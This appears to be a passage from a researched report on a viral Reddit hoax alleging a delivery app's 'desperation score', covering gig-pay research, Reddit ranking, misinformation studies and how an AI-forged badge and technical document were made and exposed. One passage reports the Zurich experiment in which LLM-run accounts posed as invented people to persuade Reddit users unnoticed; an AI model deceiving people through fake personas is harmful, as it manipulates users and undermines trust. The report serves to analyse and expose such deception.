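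A simpler test is to put drivers together and compare their screens. Gardner, in *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers*, describes an investigation in which More Perfect Union, a pro-labour media organisation, found that Uber and Lyft offered drivers different amounts for the same rides. This is good evidence that pay varies between drivers, but not that it varies with their need for money. Experiments could also produce such differences. According to *FairFare* (2025), an American project that collects drivers' pay data, Uber acknowledges on its website that it may test prices in ways it does not describe. Two drivers in different test groups could see different offers even if Uber had made no judgement about either of them.

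Uber's share of fares is also in dispute. *FairFare* gathered 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and found that Uber kept an average of 30%. In the British data the average stayed at 25%, as Uber says, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. The business academic Len Sherman estimated 40% by the third quarter of 2023. An Uber representative called that figure "wildly and historically misleading" in San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*. Sherman also reported that the average monthly income of Uber's ride-hailing drivers fell by 17% that year, a cut he called uniquely steep compared with Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Grubhub.

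Nearly all of this research concerns passenger rides. The closest evidence on deliveries is an earlier study of Shipt, a grocery delivery service, which Binns and colleagues cite. It found that a new pay algorithm raised some workers' pay and lowered others'. A food delivery app could use the methods Kala suspects Uber of using, but none of these studies shows that any does.

By mid-2026 critics were describing personalised pay in much the same words as the poster. Sheera (2026), in *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data*, an article for the left-wing outlet Novara Media, wrote that American gig workers' pay depended on algorithms' estimates of how desperate they were. The article relies on a 2025 report by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, which predates the hoax, so the poster did not need inside knowledge to come up with the idea.

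### Laws on pay algorithms

Legislators have begun to treat the practice as a real risk. In 2026, Colorado's legislature passed a bill against using automated systems to set individual wages from "surveillance data". The Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026) defines the term to include data about a worker's behaviour that a company has observed or inferred. A score based on when drivers log on and how fast they accept orders would seem to fit. The bill was still waiting for the governor's signature on 13 May, when *Colorado HB 26-1210* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, described it as potentially the strongest such law in the country. A bill in the New York State Senate would add a ban on "surveillance wages" to the state's labour law.

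On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference, the annual meeting of the United Nations' labour agency, adopted a convention on platform work that includes rules on automated systems. Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) welcomed it but found some of the wording on automated decisions vague. New York City's rules are more modest but may be easier to enforce. Delivery services there must now show workers the distance of a trip when they offer it and give them an itemised pay statement every week, so workers can at least compare their pay with the work they did.

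### DoorDash's five answers

DoorDash's rebuttal of 3 January addressed the post under five headings. On the desperation score, DoorDash said it did not use "something like" one and never would. It also said it did not set pay by tracking how much cash drivers had, but the poster had not alleged that. The score in the post was an estimate based on drivers' working habits, so only the first, broader denial answers the claim.

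The company also argued that drivers who accept more offers typically earn more over a shift. This is probably true and agrees with the British findings, but a driver can earn more in total while getting less for each order, as with the $6 and $10 offers above.

DoorDash openly sorts its drivers through Dasher Rewards, a programme that gives those who provide "the best service" priority access to higher-paying orders. The poster described the same kind of sorting with the opposite purpose, so that the most reliable drivers got the worst orders. A driver outside the programme who saw few good orders might easily find the poster's version convincing.

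DoorDash responded to the "human assets" claim by saying that it calls its delivery workers Dashers, not even drivers, and that its office staff also make deliveries through a program called WeDash. Outsiders can't check what employees call drivers in private meetings, and neither the settlements nor the research has evidence about whether they used the phrase.

The company denied having a "Driver Benefit Fee" or a "Policy Defense Center". It said that its Regulatory Response Fee helps cover compliance costs, that customers see it before they check out, and that it has removed more than 80 such fees as rules changed. The poster was right that a fee of this kind exists, but that was already public. No documents support the claim that the fee paid for lobbying.

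Delivery companies' lobbying is well documented. Parmar reported that Amazon, Uber and DoorDash together spent $18.2 million on it in 2025. Parmar also sensibly objected to the "slush fund" claim, arguing that the companies could pay for lobbying from ordinary revenue and had no need to divert a fee.

DoorDash responded to the priority claim by saying that it has no "Priority Delivery" fee. It said that for Express, its own paid option, its software puts the order first and does not combine it with others. It also said that drivers often get higher pay for these orders, which contradicts the claim in the title that the company keeps everything. The promise not to combine orders is firmer than Uber's guarantee of the first drop-off, and a breach would be easier to detect, since a driver can see whether an Express order comes with a second bag.

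DoorDash sets base pay by time, distance and "desirability", but it did not explain how it measures desirability. If a large tip makes an order count as more desirable, base pay could fall as the tip rises, even if the software does not use the tip directly. DoorDash's statement that it calculates base pay "without taking into account what a customer tipped" seems to rule this out for actual tips, but it does not mention predicted tips, which the poster was writing about. The settlement terms are a better safeguard than this statement because New York can enforce them.

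### Why people believed it

Restaurant Business reported that Los Deliveristas Unidos, which represents delivery workers in New York City, called the claims disturbing because "they fit a pattern delivery workers know all too well". The group had campaigned for the minimum rate, and the apps then moved the tip screen. Its co-founder Ligia Guallpa had said of the DoorDash settlement that theft on such a scale was part of the business model.

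The pattern is real, and it makes a new accusation against a delivery company more likely to be true than one against a company with a clean history. But it gives no support to this particular accuser, because every settlement described above had been in the news before January 2026, and a person or an LLM could have used them to write a plausible confession. A real leak would probably contain something both new and checkable. Nobody could check the new claims in this post, and the rest resembled what was already public.

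Harry Campbell, who had rejected the post's claim about priority delivery, still saw why the post was believable. He told Restaurant Business that a company whose customers care a lot about price will want to pay its workers as little as possible to get an order delivered. Readers who accept that could easily believe that a company would use a score to keep pay low.

T. Kenny Fountain, an academic who studies how conspiracy theories spread online, gave Parmar a more general explanation. Fountain regards such theories as a type of rumour that helps people make sense of the world, and thinks people are drawn to rumours about systems that "seem impenetrable to us". Delivery pay fits that description well, because a driver sees an offer for a few seconds and has no way to learn why it is $6. The poster supplied a reason, along with someone to blame and a name for the number. But Fountain's explanation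 would apply equally to a true story about a secret algorithm, so it explains why the post appealed to people better than why they mistakenly believed it.

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who founded the research institute DAIR, told Parmar, "If I had just come across that post I would have believed it." She thought the claims resembled how gig work operates. A DAIR report from autumn 2025 described Mentor, an app that monitors how Amazon's delivery drivers drive and ranks them from "Fantastic Plus" to "Poor". Drivers who fall below an undisclosed threshold can lose their jobs, according to the report, even if the bad score came from braking for a child in the road. Amazon objected that the report used incomplete data and methods designed to reach a set conclusion. A former Amazon driver wrote the report, which included interviews with only six drivers. But Amazon did not dispute that the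 ranking exists, and a reader who knew about it would not find it strange for another company to score its drivers' need for money.

Newton's explanation is more about the forgeries than about delivery companies. Newton had at first believed the AllocNet-T document. In a passage Parmar quotes, he says he would have liked to promise to be harder to fool next time, but was instead "becoming more worried" because AI systems were improving so quickly.

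## How the post spread and what Reddit did

By Sunday 4 January, two days after it appeared, the post had more than 80,000 upvotes and nearly 5,000 comments. Those numbers hardly grew afterwards, so most of the votes came before any reporter showed that the evidence was forged.

### The audience figures

The published counts differ slightly, partly because the outlets took them on different days.

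| Date | Outlet | Upvotes | Comments | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | SanDiegoVille | over 80,000 | nearly 5,000 | – |
| 5 January | Platformer | 86,000 | – | over 36 million |
| 5 January | The Verge, quoted by Slashdot | nearly 90,000 | – | – |
| 7 January | Business Insider, copied by newscontroller | 87,000 | – | over 40 million |
| 8 January | Axios | over 87,000 | about 5,000 | over 36 million |

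The upvote figures are compatible. "Nearly 90,000" is a loose rounding of about 87,000, and a day or two of late voting would explain the other differences. If the final count was 87,000, the post had received about 90% of its upvotes by 4 January.

These figures probably understate how many people upvoted the post, because Reddit displays a score equal to upvotes minus downvotes. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded r/popular, a feed of the most active posts from nearly all of Reddit, every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. In their sample, the median share of upvotes among all votes was 93%. At that share, a score of 87,000 would mean about 94,000 upvotes and 7,000 downvotes.

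Posts in that sample had a median score of about 13,700 and a median of 864 comments. The hoax finished with roughly six times as many of each. This slightly overstates the gap, because the researchers recorded many posts that were still gaining votes, but the hoax was clearly very big even for Reddit's front page.

Platformer also counted more than 1,000 gifts of Reddit gold, a token that pays for extras on the site. One reader can give several, so there may have been fewer givers than gifts.

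The views on X were for a screenshot of the post. X counts a view each time the screenshot appears on a user's screen, even if the same person has already scrolled past it, so 36 million views means far fewer than 36 million people, and nobody knows how many of them read the text. View counts don't fall, so the screenshot had probably passed 40 million views by 7 January. Axios reported a lower figure a day later, which matches Platformer's and may come from it.

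Jones estimated that hundreds of thousands of users engaged with the claims, which is plausible if engaging means doing something such as voting, commenting or reposting. According to newscontroller's copy of the Business Insider article, users copied the post to dozens of other subreddits, and hundreds of commenters in one for delivery drivers thanked the supposed whistleblower for confirming what they already felt. The actor John Cleese shared the screenshot on X as an example of greed making American life less kind. By the weekend there were also explainers on TikTok and threads on Bluesky.

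### How votes and freshness lift a post

Reddit used to publish the formula behind its "hot" ranking, which mixed popularity with freshness. The programmer mbillard, in *An introduction to ranking algorithms seen on social news aggregators*, reproduces the code. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, it comes to this:

hot score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (seconds from 8 December 2005 to the time of posting) ÷ 45,000

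The second term is the time at which the user submitted the post, counted from a fixed date, though people often describe it as the post's age. Newer posts therefore start with higher hot scores, and an older post moves down the ranking even though its own score doesn't fall with age.

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in net votes adds one point, as does posting 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later. So a post with ten times as many net votes as a rival can be 12.5 hours older and still rank level with it. The next table shows how much later a rival with one net vote would have to be posted to draw level.

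| Net votes | Logarithm | Head start over a post with one net vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 12.5 hours |
| 100 | 2 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 | 37.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 4 | 50 hours |
| 87,000 | 4.94 | 61.7 hours |

Early votes matter so much under such a formula because the first ten are worth as much as the last 78,300, which take a post from 8,700 to 87,000. The disagreement between the outlets is trivial, since the difference between 86,000 and 90,000 votes would be worth about 15 minutes.

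Once the post was popular, downvotes from sceptics would have done little to lower its ranking. Another 20,000 downvotes would have reduced its score from 87,000 to 67,000, but shortened its head start over newer posts by only 85 minutes.

However, the old formula would not have kept the post at the top for long. A post made ten hours later would have needed only 13,700 net votes, the median in the r/popular sample, to rank equally. Randal Olson's *The window of virality on Reddit* (2014) used the formula to explain why most posts on the front page were less than 12 hours old. The hoax stayed up in r/confession for days, but it may not have been on the front page all that time.

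Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, tried to work out why the formula took this shape. Miller assumed that people reload Reddit at random moments, so the chance that a visitor has not yet seen a story shrinks exponentially as the story ages. Miller gave each unseen story a value of +1 if the visitor likes it and −1 if not, and gave stories already seen no value. Multiplying the expected value of an unseen story by the chance that the visitor has not seen it, and then taking a logarithm, gives a formula very close to Reddit's. The constant of 45,000 suits someone who visits about every five and a half hours.

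But Miller's version also divides the net votes by the total number of votes. Without this step, the formula favours posts that attract a lot of votes, even if many are negative. With it, a larger number of votes doesn't by itself raise a post's rank, so a post with 95 upvotes and 5 downvotes would rank slightly above one of the same age with 94,000 and 7,000. Miller admitted that the model treats every story someone likes as equally valuable, so it would replace an exceptional one too quickly.

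None of this describes how Reddit ranked posts in January 2026. The company now discloses some of the factors it uses but not their weights. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Reddit said that its older "Best" ranking used upvotes, downvotes, a post's age and the time a person spent in a community, and that a personalised version for mobile users relies on machine learning. In *Reddit CEO Steve Huffman on surviving the AI slop-pocalypse* (2026), a February interview on the technology podcast Access, Huffman described a move away from one front page for everybody towards personal feeds. "Reddit's front page" is therefore a less precise term than it was, and two users who opened the app on 3 January may have seen the hoax in different places or not at all.

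The r/popular audit is the best outside evidence on how a more recent feed works, although its data are three years older than the hoax. Chan and colleagues followed 10,000 posts, which spent an average of 6.1 hours in the top 100. A post's odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later were 161% higher with each doubling of the votes it had received in the last ten minutes, 92% higher with each doubling of its total comments, and 39% lower with each doubling of its age.

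These are correlations and should not be taken too literally. For example, doubling a post's score was associated with 48% lower odds of staying, which makes little sense as a deliberate rule. The researchers suspect that the score was a proxy for something they had not measured. Still, the importance of fresh votes and comments is what one would expect from a feed designed to show active posts. The feed may well have treated a comment saying the story looked fake like any other comment, which could have helped keep the hoax visible.

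Posts placed higher on a Reddit page attract more readers, even if those readers do not notice the effect. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 585 American Reddit users saw screenshots of r/popular with ten posts each and had two minutes to choose up to three posts they would like to read. The researchers rotated the same posts through different positions and hid the vote and comment counts from some participants. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being chosen by about 40%, yet few participants named position as a reason for their choice.

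However, neither a post's position nor its visible upvotes made it seem more trustworthy in the experiment. This suggests that the hoax's 87,000 upvotes helped more people see it, but that people believed it because of what it said. The evidence is limited, because every post in the experiment was already popular and none had a score far above the others.

The title alone may have drawn upvotes. *The Ranking Effect* cites earlier research which found that people voted on 73% of posts without reading the content. Anyone who disliked delivery apps could have upvoted the hoax because they agreed with the accusation in its title, without reading the rest.

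### Outlets that repeated the claims

None of the outlets discussed here reported having confirmed the poster's identity or seen proof of the allegations. They expressed varying amounts of doubt when repeating the claims, but it was often easy to miss.

Andrew J. Hawkins of The Verge published a short link post about the confession that asked readers which company they thought it was about. His colleague Elissa Welle then investigated the poster and exposed the hoax. Welle's article linked to Hawkins' post as its example of the viral confession. Hawkins' post still asked the same question, without an update, when Pixel Envy wrote about it, so a reader who arrived there from a search engine would not have learned what Welle had found.

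SanDiegoVille, a local news site, called the allegations unverified and mentioned the doubts about the poster's story. It argued that the wider context still mattered despite these doubts, and that the post had already succeeded whether or not anyone debunked it. The site said in its headline that the post had "sparked a DoorDash boycott", but described only early calls for one in the article. The page shows no correction.

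Shopifreaks also ran a headline about a developer blowing the whistle, which was firmer than its sceptical text supported. The item includes a Reddit comment from someone who claimed to work at DoorDash. This person said several of the allegations were true but "corrected" the one about tips, saying that the company usually raises base pay when a customer leaves no tip and does not lower it when the tip is large. Another user replied that the two amount to the same thing. If base pay is $8 without a tip and $2 with one, the gap is $6 whichever figure the company treats as normal.

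That comment shows how replies in an anonymous thread can appear to verify the original post. The correction sounded like inside knowledge because it was specific and differed slightly from the post. But the commenter offered no more proof than the poster, and Shopifreaks cited the comment as having "substantiated" the claims.

The least sceptical account was Asbach (2026), *Developer For Major Food Delivery App Says They Use A 'Desperation Score'*, published on 6 January, a day after the exposures. The article, which probably first appeared on the lifestyle site YourTango, told the story as the experience of "the developer". It included an "if this is true" near the beginning and quoted DoorDash's denial, but used the denial only to show that the guilty company must be a different one. It did not mention that reporters had found the evidence to be fake, and closed by arguing that drivers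 deserve better than a system that manipulates their pay.

Pringle's article in Fortune the same morning was more careful because it included Platformer's finding, but it focused on the chief executive's angry reply. A famous company's denial gives a newsroom something true to report about an unverified claim. The resulting article can be entirely accurate and still introduce thousands of people to a "desperation score" that nobody has shown to exist.

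IBTimes UK's *DoorDash 'Deep Throat' Leak* correctly called the story a hoax but wrongly said the post had claimed that DoorDash used the score. The post named no company. The article also placed the confession in r/Confessions, the wrong subreddit, as the Business Insider article had, which suggests that the writer relied on other coverage without looking at the post.

Restaurant Business took the better approach. It put the word "dubious" in its headline, asked the poster for comment and got none, and reported a specific objection to the claim about priority delivery. It also covered delivery workers' real complaints. As a trade magazine, it had the advantage of reporters who know how the apps work, but any outlet could have asked for comment and written a cautious headline.

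### Outrage and the sharing of falsehoods

The post was likely to make people angry, and research suggests this may have helped it spread. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) examined about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people had shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Fact-checking organisations had judged each story true or false. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and automated accounts did not explain the difference, because they spread both kinds at the same rate. The false stories tended to be more novel, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust.

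The finding covers only stories that fact-checkers had examined, which are not typical of what people share. It also doesn't establish whether emotion causes the sharing. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied anger more directly in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*. They analysed more than a million links on Facebook and about 44,500 tweets, and ran two experiments with 1,475 participants. Links from unreliable sources drew more outrage than links from trustworthy ones. Outrage increased the sharing of misinformation at least as much as the sharing of reliable news, and people were more willing to share misinformation without reading it first when it provoked outrage.

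This fits the hoax well, but outrage also helps true stories spread, and the New York tip settlement made people angry for good reason. Readers who feel angry at a post can't conclude that it is false, only that they are more likely than usual to share it without reading it. In Platformer, Newton similarly advised people to be most suspicious online when somebody is baiting them into outrage.

Voting on Reddit also differs from sharing on Facebook or Twitter. A retweet goes to the user's own followers, who may think less of them if the message turns out to be false. An upvote is anonymous but still helps show the post to strangers, so people may have less reason to check a story before upvoting it, though neither study tested this.

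### Why the post stayed up

Neither Reddit nor the moderators of r/confession seem to have publicly explained why the post stayed up so long. Asbach wrote on 6 January that it "was quickly removed". The removal was not quick, since Engadget described the post as still up after four days, but Asbach's statement suggests that the moderators acted on 5 or 6 January.

The moderators may have had good reasons for not acting sooner. If they demanded proof of anonymous confessions, they would have to remove most of what the subreddit exists for. Until Monday, the only case against the post was other users' suspicions, which were reasonable but unproven. It was also the weekend after New Year, when volunteers may well have been away.

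Reddit's sitewide rules were of little help to the moderators. The content policy tells people to post authentic content and forbids them to deceptively impersonate a person or an organisation. A fictional confession is hardly authentic, but moderators must know it is fiction before they can apply that rule. The impersonation rule also fits the post poorly, because the poster claimed to be an unnamed engineer at an unnamed company. The poster impersonated an Uber employee only in private, with the forged badge, and Reddit's moderators could not see what the poster sent reporters on Signal.

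Moderators also have few choices once a post takes off. They can leave it up, lock its comments or remove it, but they have little influence over how high Reddit ranks it, as Chan and colleagues point out. A warning label would have been a sensible middle course from Sunday onwards. Subreddits can attach short labels called flairs, and "unverified" would have been accurate without requiring a moderator to decide whether the post was true.

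### AI-written posts on Reddit

Reddit has no general ban on text written with an LLM and mostly leaves the question to each subreddit. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues examined the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits for *AI Rules? Characterizing Reddit Community Policies Towards AI-Generated Content* (2024). Few had a rule about AI, but the number that did more than doubled within a year. These rules were more common in large subreddits and in those about art, where they often concerned images. They were less common in subreddits where people seek support, which have more in common with a confession about work.

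The amount of AI text on Reddit is hard to measure because detectors make mistakes. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the share on Reddit rose from 1.3% in January 2022 to 2.5% in October 2024. On the blogging site Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora, it rose from about 2% to nearly 40%. ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022, so much of the 1.3% was probably human writing that the detector misclassified. The increase of about one percentage point is a better guide to the amount of AI text on Reddit than the 2.5% total. The data end more than a year before the hoax, and LLMs improved a great deal in that time.

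University of Zurich researchers had already shown that AI text could pass unnoticed on Reddit. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly ran LLM-controlled accounts on r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some written as invented people such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a second LLM guessed the other user's age, sex and politics from their past posts to help tailor the argument. The researchers reported in a draft that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones, and that no user had voiced suspicion that an AI wrote them. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish.

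Huffman was fairly relaxed about the problem in the Access interview, seven weeks after the hoax. He described low-quality AI content, or "slop", as an extension of the spam Reddit had fought for 20 years, and said the site was good at "pulling the content out of the slop". On this view, users vote down whatever seems fake, and good material rises.

The hoax is a strong counterexample because users voted it up. Reddit's users found many of the flaws within hours and pointed them out in the comments, but the votes still favoured the post. The system Huffman describes can probably deal with dull or clumsy AI text, but it has no obvious defence against text that people enjoy agreeing with.

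Huffman also said that Reddit depends on the assumption that "everybody you're talking to is a person". The episode's summary describes the company's preferred test as an "ass in seat", meaning that a human must be present behind the account, though some automation is acceptable. Such a check could have caught the Zurich accounts if it had required a person to be there for each comment. It would probably not have stopped Trowaway_whistleblow, because someone appears to have been at the keyboard, answering comments in poor English and replying to Newton within nine minutes, and proof that a user is human does not show that they wrote the text or that it is true.

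## How the badge and the internal document were forged

The badge was made from a photo of a real journalist's badge. On Tuesday 6 January, the day after the exposures, Newton said an NBC News reporter had told him that she had sent the poster a photo of her own employee badge, presumably to prove she was a reporter. Newton compared her photo with the one he had received and concluded that the poster had told an AI image tool to turn her badge into an Uber Eats one.

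### From an NBC badge to an Uber Eats badge

The poster published the confession on Friday and sent Newton the badge on Saturday. If Newton is right, the poster received the NBC reporter's photo and sent out the altered version within those two days. So the poster probably had no badge when the post went up. The exchange with NBC News may have suggested the idea by showing the poster what journalists use as proof of identity. When Newton asked for proof, the poster proposed "an employee tag with my name blurred off".

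The new card had Uber Eats branding and the job title "senior software engineer", which fit the story in the post. The poster had blacked out the identifying details. At least three newsrooms received the picture: Platformer, The Verge and, according to newscontroller's copy of its article, Business Insider.

The forged badge looked good partly because it started from a real photograph. An editing tool can change only the logo and text while keeping most of the original lighting, camera angle and shine of the plastic, any of which can look wrong when a tool generates the whole image. Newton thought the result looked plausible.

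The mistake on the badge was the name "Uber Eats". Former Uber employees told Newton that there are no Uber Eats badges, because Uber Eats is part of Uber and its staff carry Uber cards. Engadget also singled out the words "Uber Eats" on the badge, and Uber confirmed to reporters that the card didn't match its real IDs. An outsider could easily make this mistake, because the name Uber Eats appears on the app and on delivery bags. Better image software would not have prevented it, since the poster seems to have asked for the wrong card.

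Even a genuine badge would have proved little with the name hidden, because the card could have belonged to a colleague or a former employee, or the picture could have come from somebody's social media page. A frightened source may have good reason to hide the name, but hiding it removes the part of the badge that a reporter can check.

### What the AllocNet-T document contained

The document's full title was "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It was dated 14 October 2024 and listed Uber's "Marketplace Dynamics Group, Behavioral Economics Division" as its source, Platformer reported.

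The dense title describes software that tracks the condition of drivers from many measurements to decide who gets which order. "AllocNet" is presumably short for "allocation network", in the style of researchers' names for neural networks. "High-dimensional" means that a model uses many measurements at once, and "temporal" means that it follows them over time. "Supply" is what Uber's staff called drivers, if the Hacker News user heywoods remembered correctly. The title sounds more like the language of a real company than "human assets" does.

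The poster also claimed to have watched the code for the desperation score going into use for about eight months, since roughly May 2025. A design paper dated October 2024 would fit that timeline well.

Most of the 18 pages described the architecture of the AI system that supposedly produced the desperation score, with charts, diagrams and mathematical formulas. Newton wrote that the document closely resembled many AI papers he had read "and perhaps half-understood" over the past few years. He lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

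Formulas are useful to a forger because many readers who can't follow one will blame themselves. Yet a desperation score would not need difficult mathematics. It could be the share of offers under $4 that a driver accepts within five seconds:

score = low offers accepted within five seconds ÷ low offers received

A driver who received 40 such offers and quickly accepted 36 would score 0.9. The company would have both numbers in its records, and it could test the score by checking whether drivers at 0.9 went on accepting low offers more often than drivers at 0.3. A real system would probably use more measurements, but each symbol in its formulas would still have to stand for something the company can record or calculate, and the result would have to predict something that might turn out to be false.

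Towards the end, the document contained an extended section on regulators, including "automated 'Greyballing' protocols for regulatory evasion". Greyball was a real Uber tool that hid the service from officials trying to enforce local rules, and it became a scandal in 2017. Newton could not see why a technical paper about a system's architecture would discuss regulatory affairs at such length. The name is also odd, because a company still doing this in 2024 would have had every reason to call it something else. Anyone trying to make a document sound like Uber could have found "Greyball" in old news stories.

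The last pages said Uber was exploring the use of Apple Watch data to find drivers in distress, who might accept lower pay. They also proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying and arguments "to infer emotional state and adjust offer pricing accordingly".

This would be a poor plan even for an unscrupulous company. The software would have to distinguish a crying driver from a sad song on the radio, then guess whether that driver would accept less money, when someone that upset might just as easily go home. The company's own records would be much better evidence, because they would show whether the driver had accepted the last ten $3 orders. A fast pulse on an Apple Watch can mean distress, or that the driver has just carried a bag up four flights of stairs. The people most in need of money are also among the least likely to own the watch.

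It would also be hard for an app to listen to drivers secretly. iPhones and recent Android phones ask for permission before an app can use the microphone, and show a coloured indicator while it is on. Thousands of drivers would see the indicator during their shifts, and some would ask why a delivery app needed the microphone.

None of this put Newton off when he first read the document. He was about to return from a holiday and wanted a scoop for the new year, and in his "state of wishful thinking" it looked like proof of wrongdoing.

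### Why a perfect match was a bad sign

Besides the score, the document supported every other claim in the post. That breadth was a reason to suspect forgery, because the allegations covered work that different teams would normally do. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company told Newton that firms write up their experiments in narrowly focused documents. A forger could write one document to fit the whole post, but a real insider looking for proof would more likely find a file that backed only one or two of the allegations.

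As a hypothetical example, suppose 500 sources offer a story like this one, and 400 are real and 100 are fake. If one in 50 real sources has a perfect match, meaning a single document that confirms everything, and half of the fakes produce one, then reporters receive perfect matches from 8 real sources and 50 fakes. A reporter who receives one is dealing with a fake about six times out of seven, even though four out of five sources are real. The exact odds depend on the figures, but as long as forgers produce perfect matches more often than real leakers do, a perfect match should make a reporter more suspicious.

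The poster probably wasn't an employee who had come across the document and based the whole confession on it, although that would be an innocent explanation for the perfect match. The poster told Newton, "I found some documents that would corroborate my claims", which suggests that the poster looked for them after writing the post. In the post, the poster also claimed to know about these things from planning meetings and from working on the code, and didn't mention any report.

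A genuine document would probably also have differed from the post in some details, because people who describe their work from memory get figures and names slightly wrong, especially if they have been drinking, as the poster claimed. A description of a working system would also have had to resolve the post's contradiction about the priority flag.

The document and the post came from the same person, so the document was not independent evidence for the post's claims. Newton asked about colleagues because he needed someone else to confirm what the document said.

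### How the poster handled reporters

Newton had not expected an answer, because he assumed the author of such a popular post would have too many messages to answer. The poster replied nine minutes later, which seemed lucky at the time but suspicious afterwards. On Signal, the poster often answered in one or two words.

A real source might have done almost everything the poster did in the early messages. People who leak from large companies are often nervous, and Newton has dealt with many who said little until they trusted him. He promised to do his best to protect the poster's anonymity and kept the conversation going, hoping that small pieces of evidence would add up.

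When reporters asked for files, the poster sent a badge and then an 18-page report, but refused requests for a name, a phone call or a colleague's contact details. A real whistleblower might refuse all of these out of fear, but the refusals meant that reporters only ever received things that a person with AI tools could make alone.

The poster's fear was also inconsistent. They told Newton they were afraid of getting caught, but agreed a few minutes later to look for documents and by Sunday were pressing for a publication date. Someone who really feared exposure would have had good reason to let a reporter work slowly, since a careless article could help the company identify its source.

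The mention of other reporters put pressure on Newton, who could lose the story to a rival if he took an extra day to check it. The poster had in fact also sent files to Hard Reset and Business Insider. This made it more likely that someone would publish the material, but it also meant that several people were checking it at once.

### The fall in the cost of forgery

Forged leaks long predate LLMs. Newton mentions a 2004 report on CBS's *60 Minutes* that relied on forged documents about George W. Bush's time in the Texas Air National Guard. In 2017, two days before the final vote in the French presidential election, Russian military intelligence leaked emails connected with Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Some of the emails were authentic, which made the fake ones more convincing. The badge worked similarly on a very small scale, because the poster had altered a picture of a genuine card.

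Forging a technical report used to take more work. For most of Newton's career, an 18-page report would have seemed credible largely because it would have taken so long to write. A forger would have needed to know how such papers look, draw the charts and keep the terminology consistent. An intelligence agency might have gone to that trouble, but a bored prankster almost certainly would not have. Length and technical detail were therefore reasonable evidence that a document was real, even for a reporter who couldn't follow the argument.

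Newton estimated that the badge takes seconds to forge and the report takes minutes. If he is right, an 18-page forgery now takes hardly more effort than a two-page one, so a reporter can conclude very little from the number of pages.

Checking forgeries has not become faster at the same rate as making them. Suppose the poster spent half an hour making both forgeries, and four newsrooms spent five hours each checking them. Reporters would have spent 20 hours in total, 40 times as long as the poster. A fifth newsroom would add another five hours of checking, while the poster would only have to send a few more messages. In Newton's article, Alexios Mantzarlis of The Indicator called LLMs "weapons of mass fabrication". He worried less about reporters being fooled than about the time they lose to material just good enough to need checking.

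Newton argues that no good reporter would have published a story based on one document and an unknown source, but that plenty would have investigated it. In January, none of the four newsrooms that described receiving files from the poster reported them as genuine, but they lost part of a weekend that they could have spent on real complaints about delivery apps.

Jones expects the problem to reach lawyers, bankers and the police, who also rely on documents from people they don't know. They may be better protected than journalists in one respect, because a bank or a court can often demand a record directly from the organisation that issued it. A reporter can ask the company about a leaked document, but the company has a reason to deny the story even if it is true.

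AI tools helped the poster make a realistic badge and a document that looked like a research paper, but they didn't give the poster inside knowledge of Uber. The badge was for Uber Eats, which has no badges of its own, and the document included things an engineering team wouldn't put in writing. Former employees noticed these errors, but the reporters who received the files had never worked at the company.

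### The fake delivery photo in Austin

At about the same time, a DoorDash driver used an AI-generated image to fake a delivery to Byrne Hobart, a technology writer in Austin, Texas. The driver accepted Hobart's order for a poke bowl, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted a picture of the food at his front door. According to The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas*, the picture roughly matched the real door's leaded glass, the tiled porch and the doormat, but its flat lighting and airbrushed look gave it away.

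The driver may never have gone to the house. Commenters pointed out that DoorDash drivers can see photos from earlier deliveries to the same address, so the driver could have based the fake on an old picture. If so, the driver and the poster both started their forgeries from real photographs that someone had taken as proof.

The driver also had to get the fake picture past DoorDash's app, which normally makes drivers take the photo inside the app instead of uploading one from their gallery. Hobart guessed that the driver had used a stolen account on a phone modified to get around this restriction. The Takeout doubts that the trick will become common, since it is so much trouble to steal one meal. Another Austin user reported a similar picture from a driver with the same display name, so one person may have been doing it repeatedly.

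Hobart acknowledged that his own story would be easy to fake. A customer could use the same tools to invent a bad delivery and claim a refund. DoorDash confirmed that the incident was real, banned the driver and compensated Hobart.

Hobart could compare the picture with his own front door, but the reporters, Newton and Welle, had no genuine Uber card to compare with the badge. They also had no control over how the Reddit poster made the image.

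## How reporters established that the evidence was fake

Most of the checks that exposed the hoax needed no AI tool. Reporters compared the poster's messages with the post, asked for a colleague and a name, and showed the files to people who knew how Uber works. They used AI software only to find the watermark in the badge and to estimate whether an LLM had written the texts. Jones credited "AI detectors and communications with Uber" with revealing the scheme, but this omits several of the checks made without AI.

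### The messages and the missing colleague

The poster's messages to Newton contained frequent mistakes, such as "informatin". In Platformer, Newton described them as a warning sign because the post had no such mistakes.

This comparison takes a few minutes and suggests that the person on Signal didn't write the post alone, though people type more carelessly in a chat than in a long post. It is much weaker evidence that the accusations were false, since a real insider could also have used an LLM. Newton doesn't describe asking the poster about the mistakes.

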